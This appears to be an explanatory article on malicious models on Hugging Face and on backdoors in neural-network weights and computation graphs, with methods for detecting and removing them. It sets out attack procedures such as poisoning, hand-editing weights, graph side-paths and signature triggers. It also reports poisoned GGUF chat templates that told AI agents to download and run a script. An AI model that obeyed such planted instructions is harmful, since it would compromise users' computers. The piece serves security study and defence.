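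Seven malicious files are too few to give a general detection rate, especially since six were built to exploit the newly discovered flaws. The two files labelled "Safe" were in a format that none of the scanners supported. A user who sees that label cannot tell whether a scanner examined the file and found nothing or could not examine it.

Real uploads have escaped notice too. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two PyTorch models on the hub that gave an outsider control of the computer when they ran. They had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They may have been an experiment, since they did not imitate a popular model. Hugging Face removed them and improved its pickle scanner.

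Scanning a large hub can produce many false alarms. If a hub held 700,000 pickle models and 90 were malicious, a scanner with ModelScan's rates would catch about 80 of the malicious models but also flag about 44,000 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 550 would be real, and people who see that many warnings soon stop reading them.

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, far more than the number of confirmed attacks.

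### Searches for malicious models

Few of the suspicious files found in a search by Zhao and colleagues turned out to be malicious. Their system, MalHug, ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese finance company Ant Group. It unpacked each model without running it, extracted any suspicious code, and traced what the code would do, such as collecting passwords and sending them to another computer. People then reviewed the results.

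MalHug covered 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The 91 include some harmless demonstrations by researchers. MalHug could also have missed attacks, because it started from a list of functions known to be risky and an attack might use none of them. The study had no independent set of known malicious models, so it could not measure how many it missed.

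In a much larger search in November 2026, the security research group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found far fewer malicious ones, just five from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes malspark's report of 27 November. All five were text models in GGUF, one of the formats that Zhao and colleagues considered secure.

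Loading these models ran no hidden code, so the rating is correct in that respect. The attackers instead used the chat template, text in the file that determines how a program presents each user message to the model. In two of the models, the template made every answer begin with a command for the user to copy. Running the command started a program hidden at the end of the model file, which stole passwords and could take over the computer. The other three templates contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script, which would work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

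ThreatRoundup gives the title of malspark's report as "GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims". That figure is based on 2,428 downloads, which are not the same as infections. Some people will have deleted the model or ignored the odd command, and those who downloaded either of the first two models before 26 November received a template without the command. The download count had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the repositories on 29 November, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

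Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, a far lower rate than MalHug's. The difference does not show that the hub has become safer, because the checks ThreatRoundup describes looked for suspicious chat templates and extra data at the end of GGUF files, while MalHug looked for code in pickle and Keras files. AlexNet and VGG have no chat template, so the scan provides very little evidence about image networks.

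The scan also checked models only as they were on one day. The attacker behind the first two models uploaded them with clean templates and added the commands on 26 November, the day of the scan. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that, a few days later, attackers created most of a set of 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that led visitors to password-stealing software. A scan of model repositories would not have covered Spaces, even if it had run later.

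Private repositories and those that Hugging Face had already deleted were also inaccessible. One deleted repository was the fake Privacy Filter, whose malware was in a separate Python script, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). No search for code or suspicious text can find harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the weights.

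## Backdoors hidden in the weights

A network with a backdoor in its weights differs from a clean one only in the values of those weights. It does the same kind of multiplication and addition, and its file can be in a format such as safetensors.

### A formal definition

Gu and colleagues describe a user who specifies an architecture and leaves the training to someone else. The user keeps back some labelled images and accepts the trained network only if it gets enough of them right. An honest trainer would return weights Θ*. A dishonest trainer returns other weights, Θ_adv, that meet two conditions:

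1. A(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a*
2. For every image x with P(x) = 1, the network F_Θadv gives the label l(x), which differs from the label that F_Θ* gives.

Here F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, D_valid is the set of images the user held out, A is accuracy on that set, and a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. P is the attacker's secret condition, which equals 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The function l gives the label the attacker wants for each image that contains the trigger.

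For the OpenVisionLab contractor, P(x) is 1 whenever a photograph contains a small yellow square, and l(x) is always "goldfish". Strictly speaking, a photograph of a real goldfish breaks the second condition, because a network without the backdoor would output the same label.

This backdoor is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses which wrong label the network gives to images containing the trigger, whereas an untargeted attack needs only some wrong label. The attacker, who trains the network, may add false examples to the training data, change the training settings or set weights by hand, but cannot alter the architecture, because the user would notice. The backdoor may not work on every triggered image, so researchers usually report the share that get the attacker's label, known as the attack success rate.

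### Why a larger test set does not help

Suppose a share q of the test images contain the trigger. The accuracy the user measures is then

(1 − q) × (accuracy without the trigger) + q × (accuracy with the trigger)

If q is zero, the second term disappears and the test cannot detect the backdoor. Testing on five million images instead of 50,000 would only make the estimate of clean accuracy more precise.

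A backdoor is hard to catch by testing even if its trigger occasionally appears in ordinary photographs. If one photograph in a million contained the trigger, a test on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would have about a 5% chance of including one. VGG-16 already mislabels about 14,200 of those images, so nobody would notice one more error. A user who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with a handful of pictures containing it, but the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

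### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network without a backdoor had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so q was exactly zero.

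To plant the backdoor, they poisoned the training data by copying some of the images, adding the trigger, giving the copies false labels and retraining the network on the enlarged set. They tested the single-pixel trigger with all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, or about 17 digits in 10,000, and in some cases it was slightly lower. With the trigger present, at most 0.09% of the images did not receive the false label.

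In a harder version, the trigger made the network label every digit one higher, so a 3 was labeled as a 4. The backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor, and more than 99% of the triggered images got the intended wrong label. The attack worked even when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set.

Some first-layer filters in the altered networks appeared to respond only to the trigger. Training had therefore built a trigger detector without changing the architecture, using capacity that the network did not need for its intended task.

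### A sticker on a stop sign

The next test used a larger network that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US signs and three stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. For each sticker, they trained a network to classify stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs.

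| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoors would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, which is even higher for the flower network than for the clean one. The bomb network is easier to detect because it loses 12 points of accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. A user might notice this by testing each kind of sign separately and comparing the results with those of a clean network.

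The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The altered network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign, but it is little evidence of how often it would work from a moving car.

Another network was trained to give any wrong label to signs with the yellow square sticker. It classified 1.3% of these signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the network without the backdoor, so the sticker alone accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

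### From American signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues tested whether transfer learning removes a backdoor. They acted as both an attacker, who publishes a backdoored network for US signs, and a user, who adapts it to Swedish signs. The user kept the convolutional layers unchanged, replaced the three outputs with five for the Swedish categories, and retrained all the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, the researchers adapted a US network without a backdoor in the same way.

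They then tried to strengthen the backdoor. In the last convolutional layer of the altered network, they had found three groups of neurons (units that each compute one output value) that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor k before handing the network to the user. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, they also multiplied the biases by k. With both scaled, a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero gives exactly k times its old output, because max(0, kz) = k × max(0, z) for any positive k.

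| US network the user started from | Swedish signs, clean | Swedish signs, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Altered | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Altered, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Altered, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the backdoor survives but is weaker. The trigger lowers the altered network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the unaltered network. The user would see only the altered network's accuracy on images without the trigger, which is 74.9% and higher than the unaltered network's.

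The paper's abstract gives a larger effect, an average drop of 25% when the trigger is present. This figure matches the strengthened network with k = 20. With the trigger, the honest network scores 70.2% and the strengthened one 45.1%, a difference of 25.1 percentage points. Without strengthening, the difference is 8.6 points.

Gu and colleagues report that this strengthening lowers clean accuracy by 3%, which does not match their table. The strengthened network's clean accuracy is 68.3%, which is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below the altered network's before strengthening. The journal version repeats the 3% figure. The error understates how much the attack reduces clean accuracy, although a user with no honest network for comparison might still accept 68.3%.

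The backdoor probably survived because the user's clean images of Swedish signs did not activate the trigger neurons. How much training changes a weight depends on the signal passing through that weight, so the new layers never learned to ignore these neurons. When a sticker appeared, the neurons sent a strong signal through weights that were still close to their random starting values. This would also explain why the network produced a scatter of wrong labels instead of one that the attacker chose.

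### Backdoors that transfer learning completes

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way to keep control of the label. Their "latent" backdoor targets a category that the published network does not have yet, such as a person whom a company will later add to its face-recognition system. One of their test networks was VGG-Face, a 16-layer VGG network trained on faces. The attacker works in five steps:

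1. Collect a few pictures of the target person and retrain the network to recognise them.
2. Choose an inner layer, and compute a small square pattern that makes pictures of other people produce nearly the same values at that layer as pictures of the target.
3. Adjust the weights up to that layer to bring the two sets of values closer still.
4. Put back the original final layer, so that the target is no longer among the labels.
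5. Publish the network with advice to freeze the layers that contain the backdoor.

The second step looks for the trigger that minimises

D(F_K(x with trigger), F_K(x_t))

summed over many pictures. F_K(x) stands for the values at layer K, x_t is a picture of the target, and D measures how far apart two sets of values are. If the user freezes the first K layers, a triggered picture and a real picture of the target look almost the same to everything that comes after. The user then teaches the later layers to name the target, and so completes the backdoor.

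The attack worked on 96.6% of triggered images in a digit task and on all of them in tests with road signs, faces and irises. It needed at most 50 pictures of the target, and with only one it still succeeded 92.4% of the time on faces. The backdoored face network was less accurate on clean images, at 91.8% compared with 97.4% for a network built from a clean starting model.

This method depends on the user freezing the earlier layers. Yao and colleagues placed the face backdoor at the 14th layer and varied how much of the network the user retrained. The success rate fell to zero if the user retrained any layer before the 14th. They recommend retraining earlier layers as a defence but point out that retraining many layers on few images lowers accuracy.

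### When the user retrains the whole network

Backdoors planted by poisoning are also less able to survive full retraining. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put one into a VGG-11 network for German road signs, then retrained the network on a smaller set of Belgian signs, and the backdoor gradually faded. When they instead reset every weight to a random value before retraining, the backdoor disappeared, because it had existed only in the weights.

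Retraining every layer is no longer a dependable remedy. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, describe a backdoor that lies dormant in the published network and becomes active when the user retrains it on clean images. One of their starting points was PyTorch's newer set of ResNet-50 weights. The attacker needs some images resembling the user's, and proceeds as follows:

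1. Retrain several copies of the network on these images, to imitate what users might do, and compute a faint pattern that works on all the retrained copies but not on the original.
2. Train the original network on the expected task and the backdoor together, while keeping its weights close to their old values.
3. Train it again to stop giving the target label when the pattern is present, then publish it.

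The third step suppresses the visible behaviour but doesn't remove everything the network learned in the second. In the main ResNet-50 test, the network sorted satellite and aerial pictures into 45 kinds of scene, and the attacker's label was "parking lot". The published network gave that label to 0.01% of images containing the trigger. Retraining every layer on clean data raised the rate to 87%, with 92.9% accuracy on clean images. The attack's highest success rate across the experiments was 97%.

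Of four older attacks that Jin and colleagues tried on the same task, the most successful reached 22%, and the latent backdoor reached 2%. The test conditions partly explain these low rates, since the latent backdoor was built for frozen layers and another of the four for language models. But users do retrain whole networks, so the conditions are fair.

Jin and colleagues think the second step matters most, because a backdoor that shares its features with the real task is harder to overwrite. They saved networks at different points in this step and found that those with higher accuracy on the real task kept a stronger backdoor later (a correlation of 0.54). The more accurate networks had presumably also trained for longer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

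The attacker must still guess the user's task. When the attacker prepared with one collection of aerial pictures and the user retrained ResNet-50 on another, the trigger changed 87% of predictions to "parking lot", excluding images that really showed one. The attack worked less often on two newer kinds of network, at 49% and 40%.

The attack failed when the mismatch was larger. An attacker who prepared for photographed house numbers succeeded only 0.04% of the time against a user who retrained on handwritten digits, even though both tasks had the same ten labels. People use a general-purpose file such as VGG-16 for thousands of different tasks, and this attack would work only against users whose task the attacker had foreseen.

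### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also insert a backdoor without training, by editing the weights by hand. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) do this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, using the fact that many neurons in a trained network contribute little. They set each neuron's output to zero in turn, check the effect on accuracy with about 100 images, and build the backdoor from some of the neurons that had little effect.

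Suppose one neuron's total is between 0 and 2 on ordinary pictures and 12 on pictures with the trigger. The attacker lowers the neuron's bias by 2. Because the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, it now outputs 0 on ordinary pictures and 10 on pictures with the trigger. The attacker then sets the weight from this neuron to the "goldfish" score to 5. The neuron adds nothing to that score on ordinary pictures and 50 on pictures with the trigger, which is enough to make the network answer "goldfish" if the other scores stay below 50.

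Few neurons initially have clearly different activations for images with and without the trigger, so Hong and colleagues increase the weights leading into the chosen neurons until the two ranges of activations hardly overlap. In the convolutional layers, they replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly to the trigger. For deeper networks, they also adjust the trigger to suit the existing weights.

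They tested four datasets and four architectures, including a face-recognition network related to Inception. The attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points at most. These figures exclude combinations where the trigger did not suit the network or where neither this method nor poisoning worked.

Editing the weights required only fifty images, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 for similar results on the same task. Editing took minutes on small networks and about an hour on the largest. Someone who converts VGG-16 for another framework, or runs a site that redistributes it, could therefore add a backdoor without ImageNet's training photographs or a powerful computer. The edited file would have the same size and layer names as the original, and only comparing the two would show the difference.

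Evidence conflicts on whether such edits survive retraining. Hong and colleagues retrained their networks on clean images for five epochs (five passes through the data), and the backdoors still worked on 88% to 100% of triggered images. The lowered bias helps the backdoor survive, because a neuron that is inactive on clean images does not contribute to the error that training corrects. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried the same kind of attack in their road-sign experiment, and the backdoor vanished after one epoch.

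Hong and colleagues retrained on the same task, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched from German signs to Belgian ones. Neurons that are inactive on German signs may activate on Belgian ones, and training can then alter them. The version Bober-Irizar and colleagues used also seems to have been weaker from the start. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, their edited network still classified 19.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 10.1% for a poisoned network.

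### Altering the computation graph

A network's computation graph is the list of operations it performs and the connections between them. In VGG-16, the graph is essentially a single path from the image to the scores. An attacker who controls the graph can add a side path that detects the trigger in the original image and feeds the result into the main path near the end.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built such a path into AlexNet and VGG-11. Their trigger is a 3×3 checkerboard of black and white pixels. The side path computes one value that is large where a small patch contains white pixels and another that is large where it contains black ones, then multiplies them. The product is large only where the patch contains both. The network adds this product to the values entering the fully connected layers, where a large product outweighs everything else.

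None of these operations has weights that training can adjust, so the backdoor survives even if the user discards every weight and retrains the network. The researchers retrained the altered VGG-11 from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. It labelled every picture as Will Smith when the checkerboard was in the corner. The attacker could not have chosen that label in advance, because the side path treats all the labels alike and the user's training determines which one the checkerboard produces.

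Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, made a targeted version for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such files. They started with a small network that detects whether a person is in a camera's view, and had ChatGPT write the extra operations. If the top left corner of the image contains a red square two pixels wide, the graph replaces the network's scores with fixed scores for "not person". The backdoor worked every time, both after conversion to two other formats and after further training on clean images.

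For comparison, they planted a second backdoor by poisoning. It worked on 73.8% of triggered images, and on 35.7% after clean retraining. Retraining had apparently removed it altogether, since the original network, with no backdoor, already gave the wrong answer on 36.2% of those images. They describe it instead as having lost more than half its effect. It was also a poor backdoor before retraining, because it cut clean accuracy from 76.8% to 67.4%. The comparison is therefore better evidence about graph backdoors than about how well poisoning can work.

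*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a larger experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights and retrained on ImageNet. Afterwards, a graph backdoor still had a 96.2% success rate, while a backdoor planted by poisoning had a success rate below 2%.

Graph backdoors are easier to see than altered weights because people can read the list of operations. An unexplained connection from the input to a late layer should stand out in a network as simple as VGG-16, but reviewers can still miss it. Childress and colleagues report that only 37% of the professionals in a study by Langford and colleagues noticed an added section.

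A user's exposure to graph backdoors depends on where the network's graph comes from. Torchvision builds VGG-16 from its own installed code, so a weights file cannot add a side path to the network. An ONNX file contains both the graph and the weights, so it can add one. The backdoor needs no program code, only ordinary arithmetic, which the format has to allow.

### Backdoored image models in circulation

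No public report up to November 2026 appears to confirm a backdoored image classifier in real circulation. The models described above all came from researchers testing an attack. Gu and colleagues did not report finding a backdoored model in the Caffe zoo.

Protect AI's scanner, which has looked for suspicious graphs on Hugging Face since late 2024, has come closest to finding a real case. It labelled a file called SoccerTwos.onnx as containing an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that any of the flagged branches can be triggered, and they call such files suspicious rather than confirmed. SoccerTwos is also the name of a simulated football game used to train software players, so the file is probably not an image classifier.

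Protect AI's total of 51,700 flagged models covers every kind of unsafe or suspicious feature, so it is not an estimate of how many models have graph backdoors. Childress and colleagues also list backdoors from TrojAI, a US government research programme, as real-world incidents, but those models belong to a benchmark for testing detectors.

Other searches have found malicious code in model files, rather than altered weights. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face as suspicious, based on what the files did when they ran. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes real malware on the hub, including a model that opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. Hugging Face removed that model within two days. Checks of this kind would not flag a network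 with altered weights, because it would only classify pictures.

Backdoors hidden in the weights may be rare because they are harder to exploit than malicious pickle files. A pickle file can steal passwords as soon as someone opens it, while a backdoored classifier is useful only to an attacker who knows which system uses it and can put the trigger in front of its camera. The searches so far could not have detected a backdoor in the weights, so the fact that they found none is weak evidence. To confirm a case, an investigator would need an unaltered copy of the model, a record of the tampering, or a way to find a trigger that only the attacker knows.

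## Searching a model for backdoors

A user who has downloaded a VGG-16 typically has the weights and a few hundred ordinary photographs, but does not know what a trigger might look like. Accuracy tests on those photographs cannot reveal a backdoor, but the user can use the weights to work backwards from each label to a possible trigger, or compare them with the weights of networks already known to be clean or backdoored. The user can also skip the search and try to damage any backdoor that might be there.

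### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was the first method of this kind, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). It relies on the fact that a backdoor makes a network's output easier to change. Someone would have to change a large part of each picture to make a clean network call every photograph a goldfish, but a small patch is enough if the network has the yellow-square backdoor.

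The method takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to that label. The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ is a picture the size of the input, and the mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a label t, the computer searches for the m and Δ that minimise

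Σ ℓ(t, F(x′)) + λ|m|

where the sum runs over the clean images x. F(x′) is the network's output, and ℓ is large when that output is far from the label t. |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how much a small mask matters. Without the last term, the search could simply paste a whole goldfish over every picture. The search works much like training, except that the weights stay fixed while the mask and pattern change in small steps.

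The result is one mask per label, and the remaining task is to spot an unusually small one. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the rule. The program finds the median mask size, then the median distance of the sizes from it (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and gives each label an anomaly index:

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

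If the sizes follow a bell curve, the constant converts the index to standard deviations. The usual threshold is 2, as in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024). Here is an invented example for a network with seven labels.

| Label | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| goldfish | 9 | 65 | 6.3 |
| tench | 62 | 12 | 1.2 |
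| frog | 70 | 4 | 0.4 |
| heron | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| newt | 78 | 4 | 0.4 |
| otter | 81 | 7 | 0.7 |
| duck | 90 | 16 | 1.5 |

The median mask size is 74 and the MAD is 7, so the program divides each mask's distance from the median by 10.4. Only the goldfish label's score exceeds 2, and its mask is smaller than the median, so the program reports a backdoor. The user can then look at the reconstructed patch.

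The reconstructed patch also helps the user remove the backdoor. The user pastes it onto clean photographs, keeps the correct labels and retrains the network to ignore the patch. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that this works much less well when the reconstructed patch differs from the attacker's trigger.

### Where reconstruction fails

The rule would miss backdoors if the example were slightly different. If the attacker's trigger covered 55 pixels instead of 9, the goldfish index would be 1.8 and the network would pass. If four of the seven labels had backdoors with tiny triggers, the median trigger size would also be tiny, and no label's trigger would look unusually small.

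Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. An attacker can train a network to classify a tench with a yellow square as a goldfish, but to classify images of every other class correctly even when they contain the square. To find that backdoor, the user would have to search every pair of true and false labels separately, and an ImageNet network has 999,000 such pairs. *SoK* (2023) notes that even one search per label can be too slow when there are many labels.

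In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found highly successful triggers for any class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including classes with no backdoor. The trigger for "airplane" in CIFAR-10 looked like an airplane. This is only a limited problem for the method, which is meant to find some trigger for every class and uses only its size to detect a backdoor. But a successful trigger alone doesn't show that a network has a backdoor, and a clean network with one easily imitated class can cause a false alarm. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution that no small change improves, and so miss a real trigger.

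### Classifiers trained on other models

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, and a classifier can learn to recognize such changes. A developer collects many networks, some clean and some backdoored, and reduces each to a list of statistics, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread in every layer. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on these lists to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, and anyone can use it to check a new network without needing photographs.

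The order of the filters in a layer complicates searching a model's weights. If someone swaps two filters in VGG-16's first layer and makes the matching swap in the second, the network behaves exactly as before, but the weights are stored in a different order. Developers handle this by using statistics that ignore order or by sorting the weights first.

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) scores detectors mainly by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

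One team's weight classifier scored 0.99 in two rounds on small malware detection networks, but 0.75 in a round on object detection networks. Its accuracy fell as networks grew, probably because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues add that backdoors may show up less clearly in VGG-like networks than in ResNet-like ones, though they caution that architectures are hard to compare. VGG-16 is also large, so backdoors in it are likely to be hard to find.

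A bigger obstacle for the user is the need for example networks. Teams in the object-finding round had 121 to learn from. Someone checking a single ImageNet VGG-16 would have to find or train a similar collection, which takes far more work than training one replacement.

### The TrojAI rounds

The US standards agency NIST ran the tests. In each round, evaluators trained a set of networks, about half of them with backdoors, and published some as examples. Teams submitted detectors that NIST ran on networks the teams had never seen, and the results went on a public leaderboard. Over the programme, the evaluators produced 19,264 networks for images, text, games and malware detection.

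The image classifiers sorted artificial pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The evaluators planted backdoors by poisoning the training data. Some triggers were coloured polygons, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture, which the programme called "Instagram triggers". A trigger might work on every kind of sign or only one, and some worked only in a certain place or colour. The evaluators also trained many networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. This was meant to keep detectors from mistaking ordinary weaknesses for planted ones.

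The table gives the best results from trigger reconstruction in the five image-classification rounds.

| Round | Networks in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |

Results depended heavily on the team. In February 2021, SRI reached 0.93, while another team's reconstruction method scored 0.61. In September 2022, the best detectors used other approaches, and one team's successful entries averaged 0.96.

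The teams improved a good deal on Neural Cleanse. A Purdue method called K-Arm focuses on the labels whose masks are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older tools. Another, Ex-Ray, reduces false alarms by checking whether a patch only reproduces the natural differences between two classes. If it does, the patch is probably not a planted trigger.

Direct evidence also shows that reconstruction can recover a real trigger. The evaluators optimised small patches on the September 2022 networks and examined those that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored networks. Where the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the attacker's label, and most looked like the original polygon.

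These scores would probably be lower on an unfamiliar model. Many detectors from the 2020 and 2021 rounds did much worse when the evaluators ran them on networks from another of those rounds, although one team's entries generalized better over time. The September 2022 detectors were also more than 20 percentage points less accurate on backdoored networks without a filter trigger than on those with one, so small local patches were harder to find. They correctly classified 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of networks with 15 or more.

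False alarms also persisted. In most rounds up to mid-2022, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Half of TrojAI's networks had backdoors, but the share in a public zoo is presumably tiny. If one network in 1,000 were backdoored, and a detector caught 85% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 15% of clean networks, about one in 177 of its alarms would be correct.

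None of these rounds used a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A 2024 competition described in the final report used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its organisers planted 16 backdoors in the network and told competitors about 12 of them. Competitors produced pictures of the triggers, and 100 people tried to recognise each one from eight options. In the second-placed entry, from a TrojAI evaluation team, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% a strawberry. Recognition of triggers that changed the style of the whole image ranged from 5% to 27%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The test measured how recognisable the reconstructions were in a network that everyone knew had backdoors, so it is weak evidence of how often a search would flag a network as backdoored.

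### When the attacker knows the detector

TrojAI's evaluators made triggers harder to find as the programme went on, for instance by adding texture to the polygons, but teams usually had examples of the same kinds of attack to learn from. An attacker outside a competition can run a published detector on the backdoored network before releasing it and change the backdoor until the network passes.

A TrojAI team designed an attack called GRASP to defeat trigger reconstruction. Most backdoors also respond to a rough version of their trigger, so the score improves as a search gets closer to the trigger, and this guides the search. GRASP changes the network's response around the trigger during training to remove that guidance. Reese and colleagues report that the altered backdoors evaded detectors that search this way and worked as well as before.

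In the 2024 work on invisible triggers, the attacker also altered the network's architecture, and Neural Cleanse did not find the planted trigger for any of the labels tested. This attack would not reach a user who builds VGG-16 from torchvision's own code. Simpler changes, such as a larger patch, a filter or a trigger that works on only one class, do not require altering the architecture.

### Pruning and retraining

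Some neurons in a backdoored network serve its ordinary task, some serve the backdoor, and the rest serve both. Pruning targets the neurons that serve only the backdoor. The user runs clean images through the network, notes which neurons stay nearly inactive, and sets their outputs to zero. Fine-pruning then briefly retrains the network on clean images to repair the damage from pruning. *SoK* reports that retraining alone sometimes weakens the backdoor enough.

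TrojAI scored removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) / S_before × (A_after / A_before)

S is the attack success rate and A is clean accuracy. If a method lowers the success rate from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a network that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on the lost accuracy.

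In a June 2024 round on traffic-sign networks, SRI compared simple pruning with two of its own methods. One rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the network's internal values as it processes an image.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
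| Correcting inner values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The final report gives the last fidelity as 0.97 in its table and 0.94 in its text. The other figures in the row support 0.94 if half of the networks had backdoors and their original accuracy was close to 100%.

Pruning left nearly a quarter of the attacks working and cut the accuracy of harmless networks to 51%. A user who pruned every download would almost always lose accuracy without removing a backdoor, because almost all downloads are harmless. SRI's methods did far better, but they learned from 288 similar networks and from pictures containing real triggers, neither of which an ordinary user has.

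Another TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, needs only clean images. The user first retrains the network on photographs with random labels until it loses the real task and the backdoor. Retraining on a small set of correctly labelled photographs then restores the real task but not the backdoor, because those photographs contain no examples of it. The Selective Amnesia paper reports better results than earlier methods on images and text.

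Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. Retraining can even activate a backdoor, as with the one from Jin and colleagues, which stays dormant until the user retrains the model on clean images.

### The undetectability proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no detector can efficiently find every backdoor if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Experiments could not settle this question for future detectors.

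They consider a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. Honest training produces a network h. The attacker's procedure produces a network h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h. How hard this is to achieve depends on what the program can access.

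Suppose first that the user can only send inputs to the network and read the answers. An attacker can then use digital signatures to put a backdoor in any classifier. For a VGG-16, the lowest bits of 512 of the 150,528 colour values in an input could hold a common type of signature without visibly changing the picture. The attacker adds a check to the network that treats those bits as a signature on the rest of the image and overrides the normal answer when the signature is valid. An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and nobody can make one without the private key.

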